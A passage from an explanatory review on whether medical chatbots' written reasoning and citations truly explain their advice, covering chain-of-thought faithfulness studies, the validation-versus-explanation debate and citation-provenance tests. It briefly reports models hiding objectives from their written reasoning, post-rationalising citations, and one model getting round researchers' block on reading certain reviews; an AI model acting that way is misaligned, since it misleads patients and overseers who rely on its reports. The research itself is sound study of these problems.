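Testing is also harder when a model can reach the same answer by more than one route. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues conclude that the written step had little effect on the answer. But suppose the woman had also had an earlier stroke, and either the stroke or her age was enough for the model to recommend the drug. A tester who deleted her age would get the same advice, even though her age had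 counted in favour of it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, and that models sometimes go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. If this holds in medicine, the reasons given for routine advice may be the least informative, since the model could have produced the advice without them. But reasoning can be unfaithful on hard tasks too, as when Haiku made up the step it couldn't do in the cosine problem.

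### What Barez and colleagues ask for

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation.

- *Causal relevance.* Each step matters. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as a hint.
- *Completeness.* The reasoning includes every critical cause of the answer.
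- *Soundness.* The reasoning meets ordinary standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness does not fit well with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then list it among the conditions that are jointly necessary. If a model concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia and reported this accurately, a doctor would have what she needed to reject the advice. It seems better to count soundness as part of justification.

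Some failures are much easier to detect than others. A careful reader can notice when a model calculates the side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct figure, 13, without comment. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) documented such silent corrections. To find an unmentioned hint, a tester has to change the hint and ask again. An unmentioned shortcut, like Haiku's way of adding, may leave the explanation coherent throughout, in which case only inspecting the model's internals will reveal it. A doctor reading a chatbot's reply can look for silent corrections and perhaps test for unmentioned hints.

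Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, to see how far researchers rely on written reasoning. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument would fail if the written reasoning didn't reflect the model's computation. The share was 40% among medical papers (14 of 35). The overall figure is rough, since human reviewers of a sample came within one level of GPT-4o's five-level rating 80% of the time. The researchers added further checks, some of them manual, for medicine and the other high-stakes fields.

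The original version of the paper, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), had the same 16 authors but used a looser count, which put the overall share at about 25% and the medical share at 16 of 42. The 2026 version separates papers that only mention interpretability, or present the reasoning to readers as an explanation, from papers whose central claims depend on it. Both versions propose to stop treating written reasoning as sufficient without further verification and to use rigorous tests of faithfulness. The third proposal changed from developing methods for checking explanations against the model's internals to reporting the results of faithfulness tests alongside any claim that a chain of thought explains a model's answer.

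For critical fields such as medicine, they want measurement and validation every time someone uses a chain of thought to explain a model's output. They don't specify which tests to run or what result would be good enough. A hospital that accepted their argument would know to ask a supplier for evidence of faithfulness, but would have no threshold for judging it.

They also respond to the objection that people rationalise too, and point to three differences. Others can check a person's account against documents, whereas people often use a model's chain of thought without checking it. Training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its text, which doesn't normally happen to people. Researchers may also inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a human mind. The first difference is an argument for checking a model's claims, which a doctor with the patient's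 records can often do. The other two are better reasons to hold models to a higher standard, though the results from Haiku suggest that inspection isn't yet good enough to enforce one.

### Good reasons that did not produce the advice

A stated reason that did not produce a recommendation might still be a good reason to follow the recommendation. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it can help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. They worry that it could also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic error. A model that copies from similar cases will go wrong when a patient only looks similar, and a doctor reading the textbook explanation gets no warning of this.

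Likewise, correct figures on strokes and bleeds would still support the anticoagulant for the woman with atrial fibrillation, even if her phrasing had prompted the recommendation. But the experiments give her less reason to be swayed by a persuasive argument. The models in Turpin's study wrote detailed cases for wrong answers because of how the answer options in the prompt were ordered. If the chatbot would have argued just as fluently against the drug had she asked "I shouldn't start the anticoagulant, should I?", then its fluency is no evidence about whether she should take it. She or her doctor would have to check the claims about strokes, bleeding and falls. She could also start a new conversation and ask again without suggesting an answer.

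## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

The woman with atrial fibrillation could stop asking for the chatbot's reasons and ask instead how many patients like her had strokes after following its advice, and how many had serious bleeds. Some philosophers and clinicians think this is the first question to ask about any medical AI. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He was writing about systems trained on large medical datasets to do one job, such as detecting eye disease in retinal images.

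### London's argument from medical history

London thinks people who demand explanations have the wrong kind of expert in mind. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load, because engineers understand the forces and materials very well. Doctors know much less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

Theories have also misled doctors, so a good account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers hoped would protect them. They developed more lung cancer than the people who took neither, and more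 of them died. Researchers have some theory behind each drug that enters development, but about nine in ten of these drugs never win approval.

London concludes that people should judge an AI system much as they judge a drug, by testing what it does. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate systems "a lethal prejudice", because their extra errors may kill patients.

London also disagrees with the usual reading of the algorithm that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The rating was correct as a prediction of who would die under hospitals' normal care. It would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed that care, and nobody had validated it for that purpose. He worries that understandable models make this mistake more tempting, because people who can see an association tend to treat it as a cause.

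London sets strict requirements for using an opaque system. Regulators should limit it to specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers should find out where its accuracy breaks down and compare it with current practice in trials that measure what happens to patients. Somebody should keep auditing it afterwards. A chatbot that will answer any medical question from anyone can hardly meet these requirements, so his argument gives less support to chatbots than it might seem to.

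The comparison with aspirin is also imperfect. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say she chose it because trials show that it relieves pain, but she may not know why an opaque AI system chose one treatment over another. London answers that doctors' own choices are often opaque in this way too. Patients differ from the people in trials, and a doctor may be unable to spell out the associations she uses to adjust for age, other illnesses or, in this example, the woman's four falls.

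### Trust without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory *computational reliabilism*. In their example, staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system called dose-AI because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

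The evidence that a system is reliable comes from outside its calculations. Developers compare its output with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects something real or just a quirk of the model. They also look at how earlier uses turned out and ask experts to assess the system.

Durán and Jongsma think that explanation tools only move the problem from one program to another. If a second program produces a chart showing which inputs affected dose-AI's output, a doctor has no reason to believe the chart unless she knows that the second program is accurate, and that program may be just as opaque as dose-AI.

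The same applies to a chatbot's self-explanation, since the model that gave the recommendation also writes the reasons. Explanations may still have value, but someone has to test them too, as researchers do when they plant hints or change one detail of a case. Even Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a system is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

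Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam gave a more practical argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. According to Holm's *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (2023), they argued that a heat map can show which part of a lung image influenced a system's output but not which features in that part were responsible. The doctor has to fill in the rest, and she will probably assume that the system used the same features she noticed. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can reveal how a system behaves in general. But they consider explanations of single cases unreliable and would rely instead on "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible.

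Ghassemi also fears that explanations make people trust the wrong systems. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, her research suggests that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the heat-map problem mostly affects images, because doctors can interpret a blood glucose level but not a single pixel. If an explanation shows that a system treated a laboratory result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, she has a reason to distrust that prediction.

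A chatbot's reasons are easy to read, so the woman's doctor doesn't have to guess what "because of your age" refers to. But the doctor still can't be sure that the woman's age affected the advice.

### The Validation View and its critics

On what Holm calls the *Validation View*, clinicians are justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has passed the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. On what Holm calls the *Explanation View*, they are justified only if they also get a post hoc explanation that helps them understand why the system produced that output.

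Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but he thinks it is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The system lists the side effects, but her doctor can't tell her why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Being told that the system is very accurate doesn't give her much to discuss.

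This is a convincing case for giving her reasons, but a weaker one for the Explanation View, because she mainly lacks a justification. She needs to know how the operation compares with the other options, what the evidence is and how certain anyone can be. Her doctor might find all of this in published trials without learning how the system ranked the treatments. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that physicians need to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, rather than explain the algorithm. The difficulty comes when the system recommends the operation even though the published evidence doesn't favour it, because her doctor could then learn what the system had found only from the system itself.

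Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can ask for both validation and explanation instead of choosing between them. They also question the analogy with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate radiography machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Explanations could help developers discard a medically implausible model before they spend money on a trial.

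They also doubt that making a model understandable always reduces its accuracy. They cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to understand as an ordinary clinical score. Someone choosing a chatbot doesn't have that option, because nobody knows how to build a simple, readable model that can discuss any illness in fluent prose.

Ethicists disagree about whether medical decision support must be explainable. Freyer and colleagues (2024) searched papers published since 2016 and found 44 that took a position. Of these, 17 supported a requirement and 27 opposed a general one. Ten of the 27 made the answer depend on circumstances, such as the risk to the patient or whether there is any alternative. Most of the other opponents called for proof of performance and openness about risks instead.

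The count shows that London's position is respectable, but repeating a philosophical argument in more papers doesn't make it right. The replies to London that Freyer and colleagues collected are more useful. Some critics say that hidden factors are more likely to distort, or confound, evidence of an AI system's performance than evidence about a drug. Others say that doctors, unlike an opaque system, can at least offer some useful information about what guided them.

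A later review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. By that standard, a chatbot that advises a doctor is easier to defend than one whose advice only a patient at home will read.

### What it would take to validate a chatbot

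Every tablet in a drug trial has the same dose, and the tablet on sale next year will be the same as the one tested. A chatbot's developer may replace the model several times in that period, and each patient words her question differently. When the results for Google's AMIE came out, Google already had a newer Gemini model than the one it had tested, and strictly the results apply only to the tested version.

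Repeated testing would help, and developers can rerun a set of written cases on every new model far more cheaply than anyone can repeat a drug trial. But such a test usually measures whether a reply matches what experts wanted rather than whether patients did better, which is what London asked for.

Even a good test result could mislead the woman, because it is an average. Suppose testers ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about anticoagulants, 20 of them about patients who, like her, fall repeatedly. If it gives good advice in 96% of the other cases but only half of these 20, its overall score is still 95%. She would find that score reassuring, although it is far higher than the score for patients like her.

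Separate results for people who fall are imprecise when the test set includes few of them. With 20 cases, a score of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A patient who falls may also have weak kidneys and take other drugs, and few patients in a test set, if any, are likely to share all these circumstances.

This doesn't settle the matter in favour of explanation, because an explanation helps her only if bad advice tends to come with worse reasons than good advice does. If the chatbot failed to account for her falls and its explanation doesn't mention them, her doctor may catch the mistake. But if the explanation includes a sensible paragraph about falls anyway, it makes things worse. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence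 that a prediction is dependable.

Babic and colleagues extend the argument for trust without understanding to language models. They doubt anyone can give the main factors behind an answer from a model like ChatGPT. They point out that people trust paracetamol without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials, the regulator and their own doctor. This seems true of paracetamol, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home may have neither a regulator's assessment of the chatbot nor a doctor to read its answer.

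### Are people owed an explanation?

Some people think we are owed an explanation even if it makes nobody safer. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure gave a political version of this argument in 2021, drawing on John Rawls's idea of *public reason*. Roughly, Rawls held that people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that citizens of very different outlooks could accept. Maclure argues that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and that an opaque AI system can't supply them.

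Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the argument fails on either of two readings. On the first, a decision is legitimate only if someone knows how the AI reached it. This reading faces the same objections as other demands for explainable AI: people disagree about what counts as an explanation, opaque systems are often more accurate, the available tools don't reliably improve understanding, and human medical decisions are often opaque too.

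The argument might instead mean that citizens are owed reasons for *allowing* AI into medicine. Da Silva finds this more plausible, but a public agency can meet the demand without explaining how the system reaches its outputs. It can require rigorous tests of safety and accuracy and give the results as its reason for approving the system. He defends using at least lower-risk systems on this basis.

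His reply works well for the approval of a product but less well for a patient who has lost a place on a transplant list. She may accept that the agency had good reasons to approve the allocation system, but general evidence of accuracy doesn't show what counted against her. She may still want to know, partly so that she can point out a mistake in her records.

The woman with the chatbot has a weaker political claim, since nobody has exercised power over her and she can ignore the advice. Her complaint would be more like a complaint against a bad adviser. Whether the law gives either of them a right to an explanation is a separate question.

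### Choices that outcomes can't settle

Researchers can validate a system only if they have a right answer to compare its output with. If a system predicts whether a patient will die within a year, they can wait a year and check whether the prediction was correct. Babic and colleagues contrast this with a system that allocates donated organs. No later event will show whether a younger patient should have received an organ ahead of a sicker one, so the people who run the system have to defend its choices with moral reasons.

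Many treatment decisions contain both kinds of question. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. They would disagree even if the algorithm were perfectly reliable about the risk. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliability justifies believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it. Holm agrees that no output, however accurate, can settle what to do for a particular patient, because the decision also depends on the patient's values.

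Suppose that for every 100 patients like the woman, a year on the anticoagulant prevents three strokes and causes two serious bleeds. She should take it if she thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke, but not if she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, because the two bleeds then count as four strokes. Even if a trial had established both rates beyond dispute, a chatbot that knew them could still give her the wrong advice if it didn't know how bad she considers a bleed.

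A claim that a chatbot's treatment advice is "95% correct" depends on somebody's view of how bad a bleed is. A patient who weighs the harms differently could get worse advice from a higher-scoring model, because its developers have made it agree more closely with people she disagrees with.

Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments, with their risks, and leave the choice to doctor and patient. They argue that a system threatens autonomy when it offers only one option, and that opening the black box would not fix this. That seems right, but a ranking still favors some goal over others. If the system ranks treatments by length of life, a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering needs to know that, and she can't learn it from accuracy figures.

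## Whether the cited sources support the advice and produced it

Citations are the easiest part of a chatbot's account to check, which is why Zohny gives AMIE's guideline links more weight than its apparent deliberation. Researchers have checked tens of thousands of statements to see whether the cited sources support them. They have done much less to test whether those sources produced the advice, which takes an experiment rather than reading the guideline.

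### How a retrieval product builds a cited answer

A product with retrieval builds its answer in stages, and a citation can go wrong at each of them.

1. *Preparing the documents.* Developers split guidelines, papers and web pages into short passages. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes this as the most common set-up. A split can separate a recommendation from the exceptions printed below it.
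2. *Searching.* The software converts the patient's question in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest numbers. Some products query a web search engine instead. Either kind of search can miss the best document, or return an old edition or a commercial website's summary.
3. *Writing.* The model receives the question together with the passages and writes a reply. It may misread a passage or add something it learned in training.
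4. *Citing.* In some products, the model produces the citation markers along with the sentences. In others, a separate step looks for a suitable reference once the sentences exist. Both can attach a reference to the wrong sentence.

A model without search can cite a paper that doesn't exist, because it generates the authors, title and journal like any other text. With search, the link usually leads to a real page, but the page may be about a different question, or be about the right one but not contain the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source can exist and support the claim but still be inadequate for the user's situation. A guideline recommendation based on trials that excluded people who fall often would be a poor source for a woman who has fallen four times this year.

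### References that do not exist

Invented references were the best-known fault of early chatbots. In a 2024 study of three models, Chelli and colleagues found hallucination rates between 28.6% and 91.4%, according to Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*

Free chatbots were still bad at finding references in the second half of 2025. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five of them the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked for ten related references per article, with identifiers and links. The researchers checked all 2,000 references by hand. For 47.8% of them, no identifier or link was right and the reference didn't appear in the article's own list. Some of these may have been real papers with the wrong details, so they weren't necessarily all invented. The rate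 was lowest for Grok-2, at 11.2%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 78.5%. Asking the chatbots to confirm the details didn't seem to help.

By July 2026, invented references had become rare in the leading chatbots with web search. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions adapted from 20 new Cochrane systematic reviews, which many researchers treat as the best summaries of the evidence on a treatment. Across 720 replies, they matched 7,676 citations to real studies. They couldn't match another 23, all from Claude, to any publication. About 3% of the matched citations contained an error such as a wrong author or year.

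A list of real studies can still mislead if it leaves out relevant ones. The average reply cited only 39% of the studies included in the Cochrane reviews. The average ranged from 17% for Gemini to 63% for GPT-5.5. Replies cited a slightly smaller share when users introduced themselves as patients rather than researchers. Each doubling of a trial's size was associated with 50% higher odds that a chatbot cited it, so people whose circumstances have only been studied in small trials may miss relevant evidence. The chatbots also cited some different studies when asked the same question in a new session.

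Liu and colleagues didn't check whether the studies supported the sentences that cited them.

### Whether the source contains the claim

The best-known test of citation support in medicine is SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in *Nature Communications*. An earlier version of the paper, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describes the steps:

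1. GPT-4 reads a medical web page and writes a question that the page can answer.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements, and software downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 judges every statement against every source. An answer with five statements and two sources gives it ten pairs to judge.

A statement counts as supported if *any* of the answer's sources supports it. This standard is generous, since a reader would normally follow the link next to the sentence.

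Three doctors judged 284 of these pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. Any two of the doctors agreed about 85% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was about as good a judge as a single doctor. It still differed from the majority on about one pair in eight, which matters more to a patient checking one sentence than to a researcher comparing models.

The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of replies were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some contradicted them. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one unsupported statement.

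Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some replies. In the earlier version, replies from GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only about 12% of replies that long would be fully supported (0.7 to the sixth power). The actual share was just over half. One reason may be that a model sometimes gives no sources, as GPT-4 with search did in the earlier version, so every statement in that reply is unsupported.

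An unsupported statement may still be true. Wu and colleagues checked only whether a reader could find the claim in the source, not whether it was true, because medical experts often disagree about what is true. An earlier version of their paper found much weaker support for answers to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice than for answers to questions based on the Mayo Clinic's fact pages. Patients' own questions are probably more like the Reddit ones.

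GPT-4o is now an old model. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent measurement of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench in September 2026 and used a classifier called HallOumi to compare the overviews' statements with the pages they cited. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. It was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

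A further 20.8% of all the statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews cited no sources at all for 17.6% of the high-risk questions and 6.4% of the low-risk ones. This may be partly because longer questions more often got no citations, and the HealthBench questions are longer than most Google searches.

The two studies used different questions and judges, and an AI Overview is a different product from a chatbot, so their results don't establish that citations have got worse since GPT-4o. But the 57% figure from September 2026 shows that newer models have not solved the problem everywhere.

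The evidence on clinical search products is more favourable but less direct. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which tool produced each answer. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, where its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points. This measured physicians' preferences, and those in the main analysis saw the answers without the citations. A smaller group who saw the citations gave similar results. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed little more than chance would predict on how easily they could verify them. OpenEvidence also supplied the main set of questions and sent out the surveys.

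*Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* tested six tools on writing about eye disease and found that only OpenEvidence gave accurate and complete citations throughout. This suggests that the papers OpenEvidence cites exist, but it doesn't show how often they support the sentences that cite them.

Being able to open the right source does not guarantee that a tool's conclusions will match it, either. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026) compared the conclusions of several consumer tools, including OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overviews, with those of Cochrane reviews that the tools were free to open. They scored each tool on how many of its facts the review supported and how much of the review's conclusion it covered. The tools scored between 0.36 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Their conclusions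 were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review.

Developers can improve how well citations support a model's statements. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that retrieves and assigns citations in several passes. The method beat strong alternatives on citation precision, the share of citations that support their statements, and on citation recall, the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Better citations make claims easier to check, but they don't necessarily show where the claims came from, because a later pass could find an excellent reference for a sentence that the model had written without it.

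### A fitting citation for an answer from memory

A model may recommend an anticoagulant based on what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved guideline that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalisation* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. It seems clearer to separate support from provenance, which this definition combines, because a document can produce advice that it doesn't support. For example, if the model applied a guideline's sentence about patients who had fallen once to a woman who had fallen four times, the guideline would have shaped the advice without supporting it.

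Wallat and colleagues point out that in products where a separate step adds references to a finished answer, the references can't reflect how the model reached it. Citations that the model writes along with the answer may reflect how it got there, but this isn't guaranteed. AMIE falls somewhere between these two designs because it drafts its plans before it receives the guidelines.

Wallat and colleagues tested a model of the more promising kind, Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it general-knowledge questions with five Wikipedia passages and recorded which passages it cited for each statement. Then they added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage. The phrase alone gave that passage no new information, so it didn't justify citing the passage.

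When they ran the questions again, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

This is good evidence that the model chose citations partly by matching words. Wallat and colleagues go further and report that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test can't establish that. The 57% is the share of planted phrases for which the model cited the altered passage. The passage that supported the statement in the first run was normally still in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from there and cited the altered passage as well. They acknowledge that they tested only one model, which is old by 2026 standards.

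The study of AI Overviews provides a more recent hint. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how well it scored on physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. If the overviews' content came mainly from the cited pages, one would expect the better-supported overviews to be more accurate. But the pages may be out of date, Gemini may rely mainly on its training, or it may add the citations after writing the answer. Agnoli and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right without comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. An imprecise measure of support would also hide a modest relationship, and the study did find a weak one among short questions.

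There is also evidence that retrieved documents affect medical answers. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, March 2025) tested three models from the search company Perplexity on 130 neurology questions. The models answered first by searching the whole web, and then by searching only two websites that carry the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines and journals. Neurologists rated the answers without knowing which search the model had used. With the restricted search, correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the basic model and by about 8 percentage points for the two stronger ones.

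Only the permitted sources differed, so the documents must have affected the answers. A patient shouldn't expect gains this large, because the questions came from the guidelines on those same websites. The result also concerns averages, so it can't show which document produced which sentence.

The effects of training and retrieval can be hard to separate, even in principle. Jung and colleagues tried to block models from reading the Cochrane reviews that contained the answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro recalled a review's identifier from its training and used it to fetch the article from another database. A citation to that review would be accurate, and the model would have read the review, but it found the review only because of its training.

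### Removing or changing a retrieved passage

A tester who controls what goes into the prompt can find out a good deal by ablation. *ContextCite* (2024) describes an efficient way to do it. Suppose the model had ten passages when it wrote the sentence recommending the anticoagulant. The tester keeps that sentence fixed, removes a random selection of the passages and calculates how likely the model is to write the same sentence from what remains. After many random selections, the tester fits a simple formula:

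score ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀v₁₀

The score rises with the probability of the sentence. Each v is 1 if its passage was in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and b is the score the formula predicts with no passages. Each weight w estimates how much its passage contributed to the score. If the guideline's weight is close to zero and b is high, the advice probably came from training.

Removing passages in random groups is a better way to find which ones produced the advice than removing them one at a time. When two passages both recommend the drug, the advice can stay the same until both are removed together, because either one can be enough to produce it.

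*ContextCite* reports tests with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, and 32 were enough to beat the other methods in the comparison. The model still has to process a shortened prompt 32 times to account for one reply, which is practical for an audit but requires a lot of computation for a product with millions of users.

Ablation can give misleading results in medicine, because when a tester removes the guideline, the model may still produce the same advice from its training. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the guideline had played no part in the original answer.

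Changing the guideline avoids this problem. Wallat and colleagues propose that a citation is faithful only if the model changes its statement or turns to other evidence when someone alters the relevant information in the cited document. A tester could edit the guideline so that it advises against anticoagulants for people who fall repeatedly. If the chatbot still recommends the drug and cites the edited guideline, its recommendation did not come from what the guideline says.

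### Tracing advice to the training text

The training data contains far too many documents for anyone to work through it by removing a few passages at a time. One alternative is to search it for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's output with trillions of tokens of training text. The tool needs the complete training data, so it works only for models whose developers release that data, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

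*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the tool's steps. For each word of the output, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts there and also appears word for word in the training data. A sorted index of the data makes this fast. The tool then adjusts the runs so they don't split words, and drops any run that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include her date of birth and her win at the Eurovision Song Contest in 1988.

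A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document led the model to produce them. Suppose the chatbot writes that anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. Thousands of leaflets and papers probably contain nearly the same sentence. The tool could display one of them, even though the model would have written the sentence without that document.

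OLMoTrace can also miss a document that mattered if the model reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this with computer code. When the researchers changed the names in a piece of code, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on very short snippets. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a percentage measure of how near the top of the results the true source appeared. It would probably have the same trouble with medical advice that paraphrases a guideline.

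Influence functions come closer to the causal question. They estimate how the model's output would change if one training document had counted slightly more or slightly less. In simplified form:

influence ≈ ∇log p(advice)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(document)

The symbol ∇log p(advice) stands for a list of numbers, one per parameter, that show how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the advice. A second list shows how training on the document would change each parameter. If the two lists point in similar directions, the document made the advice more likely. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data resists changes to the parameters, and its inverse corrects for this.

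For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would be a table with 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. To compute the two lists of numbers, they also need the model's parameters and every document they want to assess.

*TRAK* (2023) applies a related method to a language model. To test it, researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after this training, and check whether the method finds the abstracts that express each fact. The test is useful because it limits where the model could have learned those facts. But a method can score well by finding text that states a fact, even if other text did more to teach it to the model.

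Even an exact calculation of each document's influence might disappoint the woman with atrial fibrillation, because her advice may not have come from any particular document. If 5,000 documents repeat the same recommendation, each has almost no influence alone, though together they may determine the answer.

### What outsiders can test

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the training data or the parameters of their main models, so outsiders can't use OLMoTrace or influence functions on them. Outsiders also usually can't control which passages the consumer products retrieve, and may not be able to see all of them.

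Liu and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They had told the chatbots to find original studies and not to rely on reviews. Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 replies, and in 17 of those it disclosed using a review to find or check studies. ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned none. Those two may have followed the instruction or may have used reviews without disclosing it, and the researchers had no complete record of the searches to show which. Someone judging by the replies alone might mark Claude down for disclosing its use of reviews, even if the other two also used them.

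Outsiders can run the whole experiment on an open-weight model. With a closed model, they can turn off its search, paste in a guideline and later paste in an altered one. Masanneck used Perplexity's developer interface to restrict its search to chosen websites. These experiments show what a model can do with a document, but the consumer product may search differently and give the model different instructions, so the results are only a rough guide to how it behaves.

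### The anticoagulant advice

Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that guidelines recommend an anticoagulant for someone with her risk of stroke, and then, in a separate sentence, that her falls don't change this. Both sentences link to the same guideline. In this invented example, the guideline recommends the drug for patients at her level of risk but mentions falls only as something for the doctor to consider.

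The link is real and the guideline is relevant, but the guideline supports only the first sentence. This is easy to miss, because a reader who confirms the first claim may assume the link covers both. The unsupported second claim concerns the one feature of her case that makes the decision difficult.

Someone with the guideline open can tell whether it supports a single reply, though it may take a clinician to recognise that considering the falls is different from ignoring them. To judge a whole product, clinicians would have to read a large sample of its current answers to real patients' questions and compare each sentence with the page it links to. They should report the results for high-risk questions separately. Nobody needs the company's permission to do this, except where the sources are behind a paywall.

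Testing whether the guideline produced the advice requires an experiment. Suppose the company runs her question 50 times with the guideline, 50 times without it, and 50 times with a version edited to advise against the drug for people who fall repeatedly. The table shows how often the chatbot recommends the drug in two hypothetical outcomes.

| Guideline given to the model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
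|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| None | 47 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Edited to advise against the drug | 46 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

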